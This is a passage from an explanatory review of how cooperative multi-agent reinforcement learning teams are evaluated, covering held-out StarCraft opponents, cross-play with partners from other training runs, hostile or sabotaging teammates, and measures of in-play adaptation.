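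This explanation is probably incomplete. If the enemy keeps to one script for a whole battle and picks each of the two equally often, a team could learn to beat only one script and still win about half the time. Both algorithms did worse than that, so their results can't be explained only by a failure to tell the scripts apart. Learning itself had become harder or slower. Results from longer training on the same map, against the benchmark's own mixture of scripts, support this. QMIX's win rate rose from 36% after 2 million steps to 68% after 10 million, and MAPPO's rose from 38% to 57%. The mixing experiment is therefore mostly evidence about the training algorithms, and it involves no held-out opponents.

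### Testing on scripts the team never met

Deng and colleagues' SMAC-HARD benchmark replaces the old attack order with new scripts. Language models wrote these scripts in a loop in which one model planned strategies for both sides, others turned the plans into code, and another suggested improvements after simulated battles. When the win rates settled, the researchers kept the enemy's script. On each map, the enemy picks at random from several scripts, with equal probabilities by default.

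In Deng and colleagues' black-box test, teams trained for 10 million steps against the old opponent and then faced the new scripts without further training. The test covered four algorithms on 23 maps, which gives 92 win rates. Sixty are exactly zero, 17 are between 1% and about 12%, and the other 15 come from only five maps. On the original benchmark, nearly all the algorithms win close to 100% of their battles after the same amount of training.

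All the win rates in the table are against the new scripts. A zero is hard to interpret alone, because those scripts might be too strong for any team. Deng and colleagues also trained the same algorithms directly on the new scripts for 10 million steps, which gives each black-box score a comparison. In the map names, s stands for stalkers, which shoot from a distance, z for zealots, which fight up close, and m for marines. On 3s5z, each side has three stalkers and five zealots. MMM is a larger battle between two equal mixed armies.

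| Map | Algorithm | Trained on the old opponent | Trained on the new scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMM | QMIX | 0% | 99% |
| 3s5z | MAPPO | 4% | 72% |
| 3s_vs_5z | MAPPO | 54% | 94% |
| 3s_vs_5z | QPLEX (a relative of QMIX) | 86% | 50% |
| 2m_vs_1z | All four | 0% | 0% |

MAPPO's results on 3s5z are clear evidence of poor generalisation. The 72% shows that MAPPO can learn to play well against the new scripts, but the team trained on the old opponent had not learned to, and its regret is at least 68 percentage points. In 17 of the 60 cases with a black-box score of zero, the same algorithm won more than half its battles after training on the new scripts.

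On 3s_vs_5z, however, the QPLEX team that had never met the new scripts beat them more often than the QPLEX team that trained on them. Estimating regret from their win rates gives −36 points, but true regret can't be negative, because no policy can do better than the best response. So training on the test opponents doesn't always reach the best attainable score, and regret estimated this way is only a lower bound.

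Deng and colleagues have a plausible explanation for QPLEX's 86% black-box score against five zealots. Three stalkers can beat three zealots just by attacking aggressively, but to beat five they have to kite, which means backing away from the slower zealots and shooting between steps. Kiting works whichever stalker the zealots chase, so it carries over to new scripts. QPLEX scores lower against fewer zealots, with 51% against four and 36% against three. QMIX and HAPPO don't follow this pattern. QMIX does best against four, and HAPPO, another relative of PPO, falls from 37% against three to zero against four and five.

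On 2m_vs_1z, two marines face one zealot. The old zealot turns towards whichever marine is shooting, so the marines can take turns shooting and keep it running back and forth. After 2 million steps, every algorithm won at least 98% of its battles this way. The new zealot sticks to one marine, which must keep running while the other shoots. No algorithm learned to do this, even when it trained on the new scripts. The zeros show that the old tactic stopped working, but the results don't show what score was attainable, so the teams' regret could be large or zero. About a quarter of the 60 black-box zeros are like this, with a zero in both columns.

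Besides changing the scripts for the black-box test, Deng and colleagues modified the maps and rewrote part of the software that connects the agents to the game, which let two players control units. They do not report running the old attack order in the new software, which would show whether these changes hurt the teams. Some of the failures, especially the exact zeros, may therefore have causes other than unfamiliar tactics.

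### Learned teams as opponents

Scripts are easy to write and repeat, but many future opponents will be trained teams. In December 2025, Li and colleagues released the StarCraft II Battle Arena (SC2BA), where learning algorithms can control both sides. To keep battles fair, the two armies start in mirrored positions and receive observations from the same point of view. If neither side wins in time, both receive a penalty, which discourages hiding.

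The arena has two modes. In paired mode, two teams train against each other and both keep learning. Li and colleagues matched eight algorithms in every combination on seven maps with equal armies, training for 10 million steps. Win rates fluctuated throughout, and no algorithm did best on every map. DOP, which trains policies directly, led on four maps for most of the training, and QMIX led on two.

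They also tested uneven battles, in which eight algorithms each controlled five marines against six controlled by COMA, the weakest algorithm in the equal battles. Almost all of them failed, including DOP. In Deng and colleagues' tests against the scripted enemy, QMIX won 54% of five-against-six battles after 2 million steps. The difference suggests that the scripted enemy is weak, although the two studies used different software. It also shows why any comparison must account for the strength of the opposing army, since losing to a better-equipped opponent may involve no regret.

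In mixed mode, only one side learns. In each battle it faces an opponent chosen at random from nine fixed policies: eight trained teams and the built-in script. Training was steadier than in paired mode, and DOP averaged a win rate of 80% over ten maps. The opponents were varied, but the team had trained against the same nine, so this score does not measure how well it plays against unfamiliar opponents.

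The closest thing to a held-out test was a tournament in which Li and colleagues played teams trained in paired and mixed modes against teams trained only on the built-in script. Teams from both new modes won more often than they lost, and the paired-mode teams did slightly better than the mixed-mode ones. The paired-mode result is better evidence of generalisation, because the opponents may have been fairly familiar to the mixed-mode teams. The mixed-mode training pool contained pre-trained teams, which Li and colleagues describe producing by training against the built-in script. They also tested mixed-mode teams against the script itself, but this was not a held-out test either, because the script was one of the nine training opponents.

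*SLICR* (Rafieioskouei, Lucas and colleagues, November 2026) extends SMAC-HARD so that frozen trained teams can control the enemy army in StarCraft. Its opponents include teams trained with three learning algorithms and the game's built-in AI. In the "seen" condition, a team faces its training opponents again, while in the "unseen" condition it faces only opponents it did not train against.

Rafieioskouei and colleagues trained each agent to summarise its own history in 32 numbers. During training, a network used this summary to reconstruct what the opponents observed and did, and to predict their next five actions. The agent's policy received the summary as an extra input, so it could respond differently to different opponents. They also trained a simpler version without the summary, which had to learn one strategy that worked against every opponent. The table gives median win rates over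 ten training runs.

| Map | With summary: seen | With summary: unseen | Without summary: seen | Without summary: unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 99% | 89% | 96% | 87% |
| 2s3z | 98% | 98% | 98% | 92% |
| 3s_vs_3z | 100% | 86% | 98% | 87% |

These scores are far better than those in the black-box test on the same three maps, where no algorithm won more than 42% of its battles. The comparison is loose because the opponents differ, but a team trained against a range of trained enemies clearly has some chance against new ones. LIAM, an older method that also models the opponent, rarely won against unseen opponents on 3s_vs_3z.

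On the 3s_vs_3z map, SLICR did as well against unseen opponents without a summary as with one. A single good strategy is enough on that map, so a high score there does not show that a team recognises its opponent and responds to it. The summary made a large difference in two football exercises, where a lone attacker scored 37 and 44 goals in 100 attempts against unseen defences with it, compared with 14 and 12 without it. Part of that gap may come from model size, since the version with the summary has nearly twice as many parameters.

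### A study with 189 opponent configurations

Scripts still have an advantage over trained opponents because a researcher can vary them one feature at a time. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Byeon and colleagues, November 2026) does this in SMAX, a faster reimplementation of SMAC. Its settings control whether the enemy shoots, whom it attacks (the closest, the weakest or a random unit), where it moves and how it picks a target, plus a setting called persistency. These give 63 distinct scripts, and combining each with three starting distances between the armies gives 189 configurations.

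Kim and colleagues compared MAPPO with their own method, LEICA, on three splits of different sizes, testing each split on five maps with eight training runs per map. During training, LEICA separates what the team's actions change directly, such as its members' positions, from what mainly depends on the enemy, such as the enemy's positions. It learns to predict both from each agent's history. Agents then earn extra reward for actions predicted to influence the enemy's later behaviour or raise the team's chances. After training, each agent relies only on its own history.

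| Training / held-out configurations | MAPPO: seen | MAPPO: unseen | LEICA: seen | LEICA: unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 / 3 | 75.7% | 66.5% | 94.9% | 89.4% |
| 10 / 5 | 53.7% | 19.7% | 76.1% | 55.1% |
| 30 / 10 | 53.5% | 17.2% | 63.5% | 33.9% |

LEICA beat MAPPO in every column, but both did much worse on unseen configurations in the two larger splits. Adding a network that only helped MAPPO recognise its opponent raised its score on unseen configurations by less than six points overall. Neither method scored better on held-out opponents after training on 30 configurations than after training on 10, although the held-out sets differ, so the comparison is not direct.

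The drop from seen to unseen opponents may also arise partly because the unseen ones are harder, not only because they are unfamiliar. Five of the 30 training configurations in one split, and one of the 10 in the middle split, have an enemy with its shooting turned off, but none of the held-out configurations do. An enemy that doesn't shoot is presumably easy to beat, which would raise the average for seen configurations. Training another team directly on the held-out configurations, as Deng and colleagues did with their new scripts, would show how much of the drop is due to difficulty.

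### Who chooses the opponents

In all these studies, the researchers who built the benchmark also chose the opponents, and their choices determine what a team must be able to do to score well. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2025) are unusually open about this in *HLSMAC*. They designed 12 StarCraft scenarios around classical Chinese stratagems and wrote triggers that make the enemy react in particular ways. In one scenario, a large enemy force attacks the team's base but turns back as soon as the team's zealots approach the enemy's own base. The intended solution is to threaten that base and defeat the returning enemies as they arrive in small groups. Hong and colleagues expect most methods to fail unless they follow the stratagem. A score in this scenario mainly measures whether a team has found the designers' solution.

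An opponent pool can also be so weak that it hides large differences between teams. When Kim and colleagues made the enemy replace 40% of its actions with random ones, MAPPO won 93% of its battles on unseen configurations and LEICA won 96%, a gap of three points compared with 35 in the main results. Random actions make an enemy less predictable but also weaker.

Ideally, researchers would sample the held-out set from the opponents that the team will actually face. This may be possible for a game with a public server and records of past matches. For most simulated teams, no such population exists, so researchers have to guess which opponents to sample. The held-out score then strictly applies only to the chosen pool, and extending it to other opponents requires an argument that they are similar to those in the pool.

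Publishing a test set creates another difficulty. Researchers can now train on SMAC-HARD's scripts, as Deng and colleagues did. Even without training on the scripts, they can keep adjusting a method until it does well against them. In both cases, the scripts no longer test how the method copes with unfamiliar opponents.

### How far the test opponents are from the training ones

The "unseen" opponents in Rafieioskouei and colleagues' experiments vary widely in how unfamiliar they are. In one predator-prey test, they are new combinations of predators that the prey met in training. In the two football exercises, the training defences come from one algorithm, IPPO, and use three tactics. The ten held-out defences come from another, MAPPO. Seven of them use the same three tactics, and three use a new one in which players guard zones of the pitch. A team could therefore average well across the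 ten even if it couldn't cope with the new tactic.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a held-out configuration may differ from a training configuration in only one setting. This is true of two of the three held-out configurations in their smallest split and seven of the ten in their largest. In the middle split, every held-out configuration differs from every training configuration in at least two settings.

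However, counting the settings that differ between two configurations is a poor measure of the distance between them. MAPPO's win rate dropped by 34 points in the middle split and by 36 in the largest, even though most of the held-out configurations in the largest had closer neighbours in training. Changing just an enemy's target from the nearest unit to the weakest reverses what a wounded marine should do, while changing the starting distance may hardly affect the right tactics.

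A more useful measure would be based on how the opponents affect play. If p is a training opponent and q is a held-out one, the distance from p to q could be the regret of p's best response when it plays against q:

d(p, q) = V(BR(q), q) − V(BR(p), q).

If this distance is near zero, a team that has mastered p already knows how to play against q, so including q in the test adds little. The distance from p to q can differ from the distance from q to p. For example, a kiting team trained against five zealots may beat three, while an aggressive team trained against three may lose to five. Researchers would have to use approximate best responses, which can be badly misleading, as the QPLEX result shows. Even so, a table of these distances would be more informative than just calling the opponents "unseen".

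### What an average can hide

Kim and colleagues choose configurations with equal probability during evaluation and report the average win rate. LEICA's 33.9% on the largest held-out set could mean that it wins about a third of its battles against every opponent, or that it nearly always beats a few opponents and loses to the rest. In the second case, the team would have serious gaps that the average doesn't show.

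A high average makes severe failures even easier to miss. Suppose a team wins 95% of its battles against each of nine held-out opponents and none against the tenth. It averages 85.5%, slightly more than a team that wins 85% against all ten. Preferring the first team is reasonable if the tenth opponent is rare and losing to it is no worse than any other defeat, but not if one defeat would be a disaster or if opponents can copy the tenth one's tactics.

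A held-out set may also contain no opponent that beats the team. If one opponent in 20 always does, ten randomly chosen opponents have about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of including none of these. Researchers would need 59 opponents for a 95% chance of including at least one. These figures assume independent random sampling. Ten variations on a few scripts, or ten teams trained by the same algorithm, are less varied than ten independently sampled opponents.

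Playing more games does not make up for having few opponents. If the team's true win rate varies between opponents with a standard deviation of σ, its average win rate over K sampled opponents has a standard error of at least σ/√K, no matter how many games it plays against each. With σ at 30 percentage points and K at 10, the standard error is at least about 9.5 points, which is large enough to reverse the order of two teams with similar scores.

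Equal weights are also less neutral than they look. If a pool contains six near-copies of one easy opponent and four distinct hard ones, the easy style accounts for 60% of the score. Adding more copies would raise the team's average without any change in the team. Researchers who know how often each kind of opponent occurs can weight the scores accordingly:

Ĝ(π) = Σ w(y) J(π, y), where the weights w(y) add up to 1.

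If evaluators don't know how likely a team is to face each opponent, they can group similar opponents, give each group equal weight, and check whether the ranking of teams stays the same under other reasonable weights.

Publishing the team's score against each opponent would let readers weight the opponents as they choose and see the worst result. Researchers should measure that worst result again on new games, as they should with the strongest of several trained adversaries. The pool of opponents is finite, so an opponent trained specifically against the team may still lower its score further.

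## The case for changing the teammates

Whether an opponent was trained to beat a team or held out from the team's training, it faces the same members who learned together. Some researchers argue that tests with such opponents do not measure how well the members cooperate. To measure cooperation, an experimenter has to replace a member, let one fail or turn one hostile.

Suppose two guards watch two doors, and a thief escapes if nobody is at the door it chooses. In one training run, guard 1 learns to always take the left door and guard 2 the right. In another run, they learn the reverse. Each pair has its own private convention for dividing the doors, and a trained adversary would find nothing to exploit in either pair because both doors are always guarded. But if guard 1 from the first run is paired with guard 2 from the second, both stand at the left door, and a thief that chooses the right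 door always escapes.

### Partners from separate training runs

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a measure of this dependence called joint-policy correlation. They studied pairs of agents that learn independently, each treating the other as part of its environment. They repeated the same training several times, changing only the random seed, and then paired every first player with every second player for 100 episodes. The pairs' combined rewards fill a square matrix like the one for cross-play. If D is the mean of the diagonal, where the partners trained together, and O is the mean of the other entries, the proportional loss is

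(D − O) / D.

One of their games was laser tag, in which an agent sees only part of a grid and scores a point each time it hits the other agent twice with a light beam. On a small map, D was 30.44 and O was 20.03, so agents lost 10.41/30.44, or 34.2%, of their reward when they played with a partner from another run. On the largest of three maps, where agents saw less of what was going on, the mean fell from 20.15 to 5.71, a loss of 71.7%. (Training against a mixture of earlier policies reduced these losses considerably.)

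The loss was close to zero in two other games, at 0.3% when the agents collected apples and 2.2% when each had to find its way to a destination. Lanctot and colleagues think this is because neither game required coordination. The agents in the second game shared a reward, since they scored only when both had arrived, but neither needed the other's help to get there. A small loss is therefore reassuring only if the task forces agents to coordinate.

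Laser tag is a strange test of teamwork because the players shoot each other. Players lose no points when hit, so the combined reward is a count of successful tags. The large losses in reward show that the agents' habits suited each other, but not that the agents helped each other.

### One hostile member in StarCraft

A partner from another training run still tries to score, but Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested a teammate that works against the team. They took a team trained with QMIX on a SMAC map with two stalkers and three zealots on each side. They froze four of the five members and trained a new policy for the remaining stalker, rewarding it for lowering the team's score. When this policy controlled the stalker, the team's win rate fell from 99.8% to 0%.

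The full attack altered the stalker's observations so that its own network chose the harmful actions. This cut the win rate from 98.9% to 0%. The changes were fairly small, totalling 8.3 on average across 96 inputs that each range from −1 to 1, but calculating them required access to the stalker's network.

Even a stalker that acted at random reduced the win rate to 3.4%, so most of the damage came from losing a useful fifth member, and deliberate hostility added little. The hostile stalker's behaviour fits this explanation. It left its team at once, so four units fought five for most of the battle. It hid until the others were nearly dead, then usually walked into the enemy's sight and died too.

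The other four teammates may have had no chance of winning, so the zero win rate does not show that they responded badly. To find out whether they could have won, an experimenter would have to train them for this situation and see how often they win.

### Faults and attacks of different strength

Kazari and Dán (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, ran this kind of comparison on the same map. They start from the premise that the worst possible teammate is a poor model of a faulty one. A team prepared only for sabotage may respond badly to a robot with a broken sensor, because that robot is not trying to ruin the mission.

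They grade attacks by the harm done to a reference team. Let V₀ be that team's score when everyone cooperates, V its score under a given attack, and V_min the lowest score that any attack on the same member can force on it. The attack's severity is

η = (V₀ − V) / (V₀ − V_min),

which runs from 0 for a harmless change to 1 for the worst attack. They divided this range into four equal bands and trained the most damaging attack within each band against the team that was learning to resist it. Their measure of success is Bayesian regret, which averages the other members' regret over the attacks according to how likely each attack is.

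To estimate the best achievable score, Kazari and Dán trained a separate defending team for each attack and told it which attack it faced. The table compares these specialists with an ordinary team trained with MAPPO and a team trained with their method, BATPAL. A BATPAL team trains against all four bands and continually estimates which member is compromised and how severely. Only the matching specialist trained against each of the last two attacks. These attacks are also designed to keep the compromised member's behaviour looking normal, the second more so than the first.

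| Attack | Ordinary team | BATPAL | Specialist team |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 98% | 100% |
| Severity band 1 (mildest) | 58% | 66% | 96% |
| Severity band 2 | 11% | 55% | 94% |
| Severity band 4 (worst) | 0% | 70% | 73% |
| Disguised attack 1 | 10% | 52% | 83% |
| Disguised attack 2 | 38% | 71% | 90% |

The specialists won 73% of their battles against the worst band, so the other four units can usually win even when the fifth is hostile. The ordinary team's win rate of zero was therefore mostly avoidable. The collapse that Lin and colleagues found was probably mostly avoidable too, although their attack and learning algorithm were different.

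The ordinary team's regret was also larger in band 2 (83 points) than in band 4 (73 points). A test that used only the worst attack would have missed the case in which the team had the most room to improve.

Kazari and Dán say BATPAL achieves nearly no regret in many cases. On this map, that was true in band 4, but BATPAL trailed the specialist by 39 points in band 2 and by 31 against the first disguised attack. The specialists' scores are only estimates of what was possible, and in a foraging game BATPAL scored slightly higher than the specialist against one of the attacks.

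Team size matters too. On a map with ten units a side, the ordinary team still won 55% of its battles against the band 4 attack, presumably because one unit in ten is easier to do without than one in five.

Removing BATPAL's running estimate cut its win rate against another unseen attack from 72% to 33%. Giving the team the true severity band instead yielded only 34%. Kazari and Dán explain that the band indicates how harmful an attack is but not how the compromised member behaves.

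### Reusing hostile teammates

Training a new hostile member against every team is slow. *Learning and Testing Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Phan, Gabor and colleagues, 2020) proposes training hostile teammates once and using them to test many teams. Its method, ARTS, trains a cooperative agent and a hostile agent for each position in the team. In every episode, it fills a fixed share of the positions, chosen at random, with hostile agents. Afterwards, an experimenter can put the hostile agents into another frozen team without knowing how that team works.

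They tried this in a simulated factory where four or eight agents had to visit the right machines and then reach an exit, along paths narrow enough for agents to block one another. They measured how often the remaining cooperative agents failed to finish, averaged over six kinds of team. The most effective hostile agents caused failure rates of 67% in teams of four and 71% in teams of eight. Replacements that acted at random caused the fewest failures at both team sizes.

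Phan and colleagues call this rate the probability of detecting a flaw, which overstates what the test shows. Two of the six kinds of team did badly in every test. A third kind had failed to get even one of its eight agents through the factory in training, when all the agents were cooperating. The rate therefore includes failures caused by general incompetence and by situations that no team could have handled. Phan and colleagues are more careful about interpreting success, and warn that a team that passes may still be faulty.

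The follow-up, Phan, Belzner and colleagues (2021), in *Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Value Decomposition*, introduced a training method called RADAR and a fuller test scheme with three sets of teammates:

- the partners from the team's own training;
- cooperative agents from other training runs, which fill half the positions;
- hostile agents from other training runs, which fill a quarter, half or three quarters of the positions.

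The score is the total achieved by the remaining original members, divided by their number. Without this division, a team with one hostile member would look better than a team with three simply because more of its original members remained. The cooperation score is the average over the second set, and the worst-case score is the lowest result in the second and third sets. For the four-agent factory, Phan and colleagues also calculated the best score to expect when hostile agents block the entrance, which shows how much of a poor result was unavoidable.

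Ordinary cooperative training gave the best cooperation scores in three of four settings, though RADAR was often close behind. RADAR had the best worst-case scores in three of the four. In the factory, the ordinary methods did much worse in the worst case with 16 agents than with four, although one might expect a larger team to have more members to spare.

A much larger comparison, *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, points to the same conclusion. Across more than 82,620 experiments, it found that policies tuned for cooperation often lack robustness and resilience. It defines resilience as the ability to recover after a disruption, which is narrower than Phan and colleagues' definition.

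Scores with friendly and hostile replacements are worth reporting separately because the right response to each may differ. *Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Adversaries* (Fujimoto, Chatterjee and Ganguly, 2022) points out that an agent may need to treat an adversary differently from a partner with little skill. For example, a footballer might wait for an easier moment to pass to a clumsy teammate, but should stop passing to one who keeps giving the ball to the other side on purpose.

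### The partner who refuses

A serious objection to using hostile teammates at all is that they can make the worst-case score useless for comparing agents. Suppose two agents must lift an object together for a reward of 1, and the hostile partner does not lift. Every policy then scores 0, including the best one possible.

Outside opponents rarely cause this problem. In a symmetric contest between two teams, good play guarantees at least an even result on average, so a worst-case score below that reveals a real weakness. An essential teammate can remove any such guarantee by not contributing.

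The same problem affects training. Wang and colleagues compared several ways of producing practice partners, including one that trains partners to minimize the agent's score. That method gave the worst results in a foraging game and in the Overcooked kitchen where neither cook can serve a soup alone, but the best results in a kitchen where each cook has everything needed to work independently.

One reply is to limit what the hostile partner may do, so that the worst-case score separates agents that persist from agents that give up. Suppose the partner must lift on at least three of ten attempts but can choose which ones. In the worst case, an agent that tries every time succeeds three times, while one that gives up after a single failure never succeeds, because the partner refuses on the first attempt.

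The result depends on the limit, however, and a limit that looks strict may still allow severe harm. Lin and colleagues restricted their adversary to small changes in one agent's observations and still reduced the win rate to zero. Severity bands limit the harm directly, but only for the reference team. The BATPAL team won 70% of its battles against the band 4 attack and only 55% against the supposedly milder one in band 2. Testing teams under several limits and reporting all the results would be better than choosing one limit and treating it as natural.

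Another reply is to measure regret instead of the score. Regret is the gap between a policy's score and the best score any policy could get with the same partner. Every policy has zero regret with a partner who always refuses to cooperate, or with the cook who blocks the kitchen door, so an adversary trained to maximise regret gains nothing by refusing. It has to find a partner with whom another policy would have succeeded.

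The remaining reply is to admit only partners who can cooperate with someone, as Wang and colleagues do with their competence condition. In *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (2022), Rahman, Fosong and colleagues call such partners feasible and take the condition from 2010 work by Peter Stone and colleagues. The condition excludes the partner who always refuses to cooperate and any partner too incompetent for anyone to work with.

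### Partners who demand a secret code

Regret and the feasibility condition both rule out a partner who refuses everyone, but not a partner who refuses nearly everyone. Suppose the partner lifts only if the other agent first taps a particular code on the object, and walks away for good after a wrong code. Someone who knows the code scores 1, so the partner is feasible. If there are k possible codes, any policy must give at least one of them a probability of 1/k or less. Its regret with the partner who wants that code is at least

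1 − 1/k.

With 1,000 codes, every policy has a worst-case regret of at least 0.999, so the worst case again does not separate good policies from bad ones.

Researchers have encountered such partners in practice. To produce varied teammates, some methods train each one to score highly with its intended partner and badly with everyone else's. Rahman, Cui and Stone (2023), in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*, explain that this can lead to self-sabotage, where a teammate deliberately spoils the task unless the other agent behaves exactly like its intended partner. An agent can learn to work with such a teammate only if it happens to find the right sequence of actions.

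Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the fact that the feasibility condition applies only to the start of an episode. A partner can behave perfectly in every situation that its ideal partner would reach and ruin the task in all others. ROTATE, their training method, therefore rewards generated partners for remaining competent in the situations they reach with the agent being trained as well. In the lifting example, a partner who walks away after a wrong code would score poorly, because nobody can then lift the object. A partner who allows another try would score well, and an agent with a memory could try the codes until one works.

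The test of this idea was a five-round game in which two agents score a point for choosing the same side of a coin. Either agent can also choose sabotage, which subtracts a point and ends the game. Partners trained only to maximise regret from the start of the game were almost certain to choose sabotage in more than a third of the 341 possible situations. Partners trained with ROTATE almost never chose it, so the remedy clearly works in a game this small.

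Wang and colleagues designed ROTATE for training, but an evaluator could use the same kind of reward to train a difficult partner against a frozen agent. However, this reward may exclude some realistic partners. They describe a robot chef that cooks well but stops for the rest of the episode if anyone comes too close. A regret-maximising adversary might do this to lower the agent's score, but an ordinary robot might do it because it has a cautious safety system. Wang and colleagues therefore define sabotage by the objective that produced the behaviour, not by the behaviour itself. An evaluator who expects the agent to work with the cautious robot should keep it in the test, whatever its competence score.

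### Averages over unfamiliar partners

Research on ad hoc teamwork mostly avoids the worst case. For K partners p₁ to p_K that the agent has not met in training, Rahman and colleagues measure

M(π) = (1/K) Σ V(π, pᵢ),

the agent's average score with them, where every partner must be feasible. They call this robustness, but an average over unfamiliar partners is a measure of generalisation.

The choice of partners matters as much here as the choice of opponents does in other tests. Rahman and colleagues give the example of an agent that scores by meeting its partner at one of two landmarks, A or B. A pool could contain many partners who take different routes to A. An agent that always goes to A would do well with all of them but fail with a partner who prefers B. Rahman and colleagues call these differences in route superficial, because the same best response works for every partner in the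 pool.

The size of a pool is therefore less informative than the number of different responses its partners require. Rahman, Cui and Stone define a minimum coverage set as a set of policies that includes a best response to every possible partner, but no longer would if any policy were removed. In the landmark example, the set might consist of going to A and going to B, so a test pool should include at least one partner for which each is the best response. In complex games nobody can list the whole set, so researchers have to approximate it.

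Wang and colleagues built a pool of 9 to 13 partners for each task from trained agents and hand-written programs, and removed candidates that added no variety in cross-play. They divided each score by an estimate of the best score possible with that partner, so that easy partners would not dominate the average. They raised the estimate whenever a policy beat it. This avoids the kind of negative regret QPLEX had in the StarCraft tests, although the estimate may still be too low.

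Melting Pot, a collection of test scenarios that DeepMind released in 2021, extends the approach to larger groups and to games in which the players' interests only partly coincide. Each scenario places the agents under test among co-players they did not meet in training. The tested agents are the majority in some scenarios and the minority in others. The score is their average reward alone, so, as in the RADAR scheme, the co-players' success or failure does not directly enter it. Melting Pot shows how well agents generalise to the chosen co-players, but it fixes those co-players in advance and does not search for the ones that would do the most damage.

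### Four families of partners

*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) tested agents with partners from four different training procedures. The task is a version of Lunar Lander, a simple game about landing a spacecraft. The agent under test controls the main engine and its partner controls the side thrusters, so neither can land alone.

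The four families of partners differ in how they learned:

- Constrained partners have slow reactions and imprecise perception, with limits taken from research on human physiology.
- Population partners come from a group of agents that trained against one another.
- Checkpoint partners are copies saved at three levels of skill during self-play.
- Co-trained partners learned alongside a particular teammate.

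Simmons and colleagues trained ten agents with each family and tested them with new partners from all four, over 96,000 episodes in total. The table gives average scores.

| Family the agent trained with | New partners from the same family | Partners from the other three | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained | 203.4 | 266.6 | +63.1 |
| Population | 277.9 | 242.9 | −34.9 |
| Checkpoint | 280.1 | 232.6 | −47.6 |
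| Co-trained | 242.7 | 222.7 | −19.9 |

Only the agents trained with constrained partners improved with unfamiliar families, but this doesn't show that such training produces the most adaptable agents. Constrained partners were the hardest to work with for every kind of agent. The agents trained with them moved from the hardest family to three easier ones, while all the others had the hardest family added to their test. Simmons and colleagues acknowledge that the changes are not comparable for this reason.

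Their other figures imply that, without the constrained partners, population-trained agents average about 268 with the two remaining unfamiliar families, a fall of 10 points instead of 35. Checkpoint-trained agents average about 258, a fall of 22 points instead of 48. More than half of each drop therefore came from this one difficult family.

A fairer comparison tests two kinds of agent with the same partners, from families that neither trained with. On this test, Simmons and colleagues found no clear difference between agents trained with constrained partners and those trained with population or checkpoint partners, but the constrained-trained agents beat the co-trained ones by 27.5 points. With constrained partners, the constrained-trained agents scored about 21 points more than checkpoint-trained agents and 30 more than co-trained agents, but were not clearly ahead of population-trained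 agents.

Scores also varied far more across the constrained partners than across the others. For every kind of agent, the standard deviation across the 15 constrained partners was more than 100 points, compared with 7 to 29 points in the other families. The average for the constrained family is therefore much less precise, and two agents with the same average may cope with quite different partners.

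No one yet knows whether any of these scores predict success with people. Simmons and colleagues plan a study in which 100 people will play with all four kinds of agent. Human partners may also change how they play as they get used to an agent, which the frozen partners in this test could not do.

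## The case for measuring change during play

A team can do well against trained adversaries, unfamiliar opponents and new teammates while behaving the same way with all of them. Some researchers therefore call an agent adaptive only if it works out what its co-players are doing and changes its own behaviour to do better. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) points out that training with varied partners doesn't guarantee this, because the agent may learn one policy that works passably with everyone, or ignore its partner. *Multi-Robot Open Adaptive Teaming Across Unseen Environments, Partners, and Scales* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more loosely. It counts good performance with new partners as adaptability even at first contact, when a robot has had no chance to learn anything about them.

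Suppose two teams each play ten matches against the same opponent. One has a 60% chance of winning every match. The other starts at 42%, gains four percentage points with each match and reaches 78% in the tenth. Both average 60%, so the average alone does not show which team improved.

A score against a trained adversary has the same limitation and another. The adversary trains against the whole frozen policy, including any rule for adjusting, so it may learn to mislead a team that adapts. For example, it could attack on the left until the defenders move to that side, then attack on the right.

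### Fixed parameters and fixed behaviour

A team with memory can still change its behaviour after its parameters θ are frozen, because its policy π_θ(a | h) also depends on the history h. A memoryless policy, π_θ(a | o), depends only on the current observation o, so it responds the same way to two opponents who present the same observation, whatever they did earlier.

Even a memoryless policy can respond to who its opponent is. Smith, Anthony and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Play Against Any Mixture of Opponents*, trained a separate response to each of five frozen opponents in a small football game on a grid. They also trained a classifier to guess the opponent from the current observation alone. The agent values each action a by averaging over the opponents:

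Q(o, a) = Σ ψ(y | o) Q(o, a | y),

where ψ(y | o) is the estimated probability that the opponent is y, and Q(o, a | y) is the value of the action against y. This agent did slightly better across mixtures of the five opponents than one trained directly against an even mixture. The method can work because different opponents tend to lead the game into different positions. However, the guess starts afresh at every step, so the agent cannot build up evidence.

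The environment can also serve as a memory. A cook that sees several plates on a counter can guess that its partner likes to collect plates, without remembering who put them there. A policy's response to its co-player therefore doesn't prove that it remembers anything.

### Adjusting within a match, between matches and by further training

Some policies infer what a co-player is doing during a match and discard that information when the match ends. Others keep their memory across repeated matches with the same co-player. Both kinds can adapt while their parameters stay frozen. An evaluator has to know what memory carries over between matches, because a team that adjusts over five matches will look rigid if the evaluator clears its memory after each one.

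Further training after deployment changes the agent's parameters and is usually slow, as Nekoei and colleagues found in Hanabi. In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026) gave an Overcooked agent 50 episodes of further training with each of nine new partners. The agent averaged 29.4 points per episode at a learning rate too low to change it much, 29.9 at ten times that rate, and 22.1 at the highest rate they tabulated.

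### What to measure

The simplest measure is the average score by match number. The experimenter clears the policy's memory, has it play a series of matches with one co-player, and repeats this process many times. V₁ is the average score in the first match of a series, V₂ the average in the second, and so on. If the co-player is frozen and has no memory, any systematic rise in these averages must come from the policy under test. If the co-player can also learn, as people do, the rise may come from either side.

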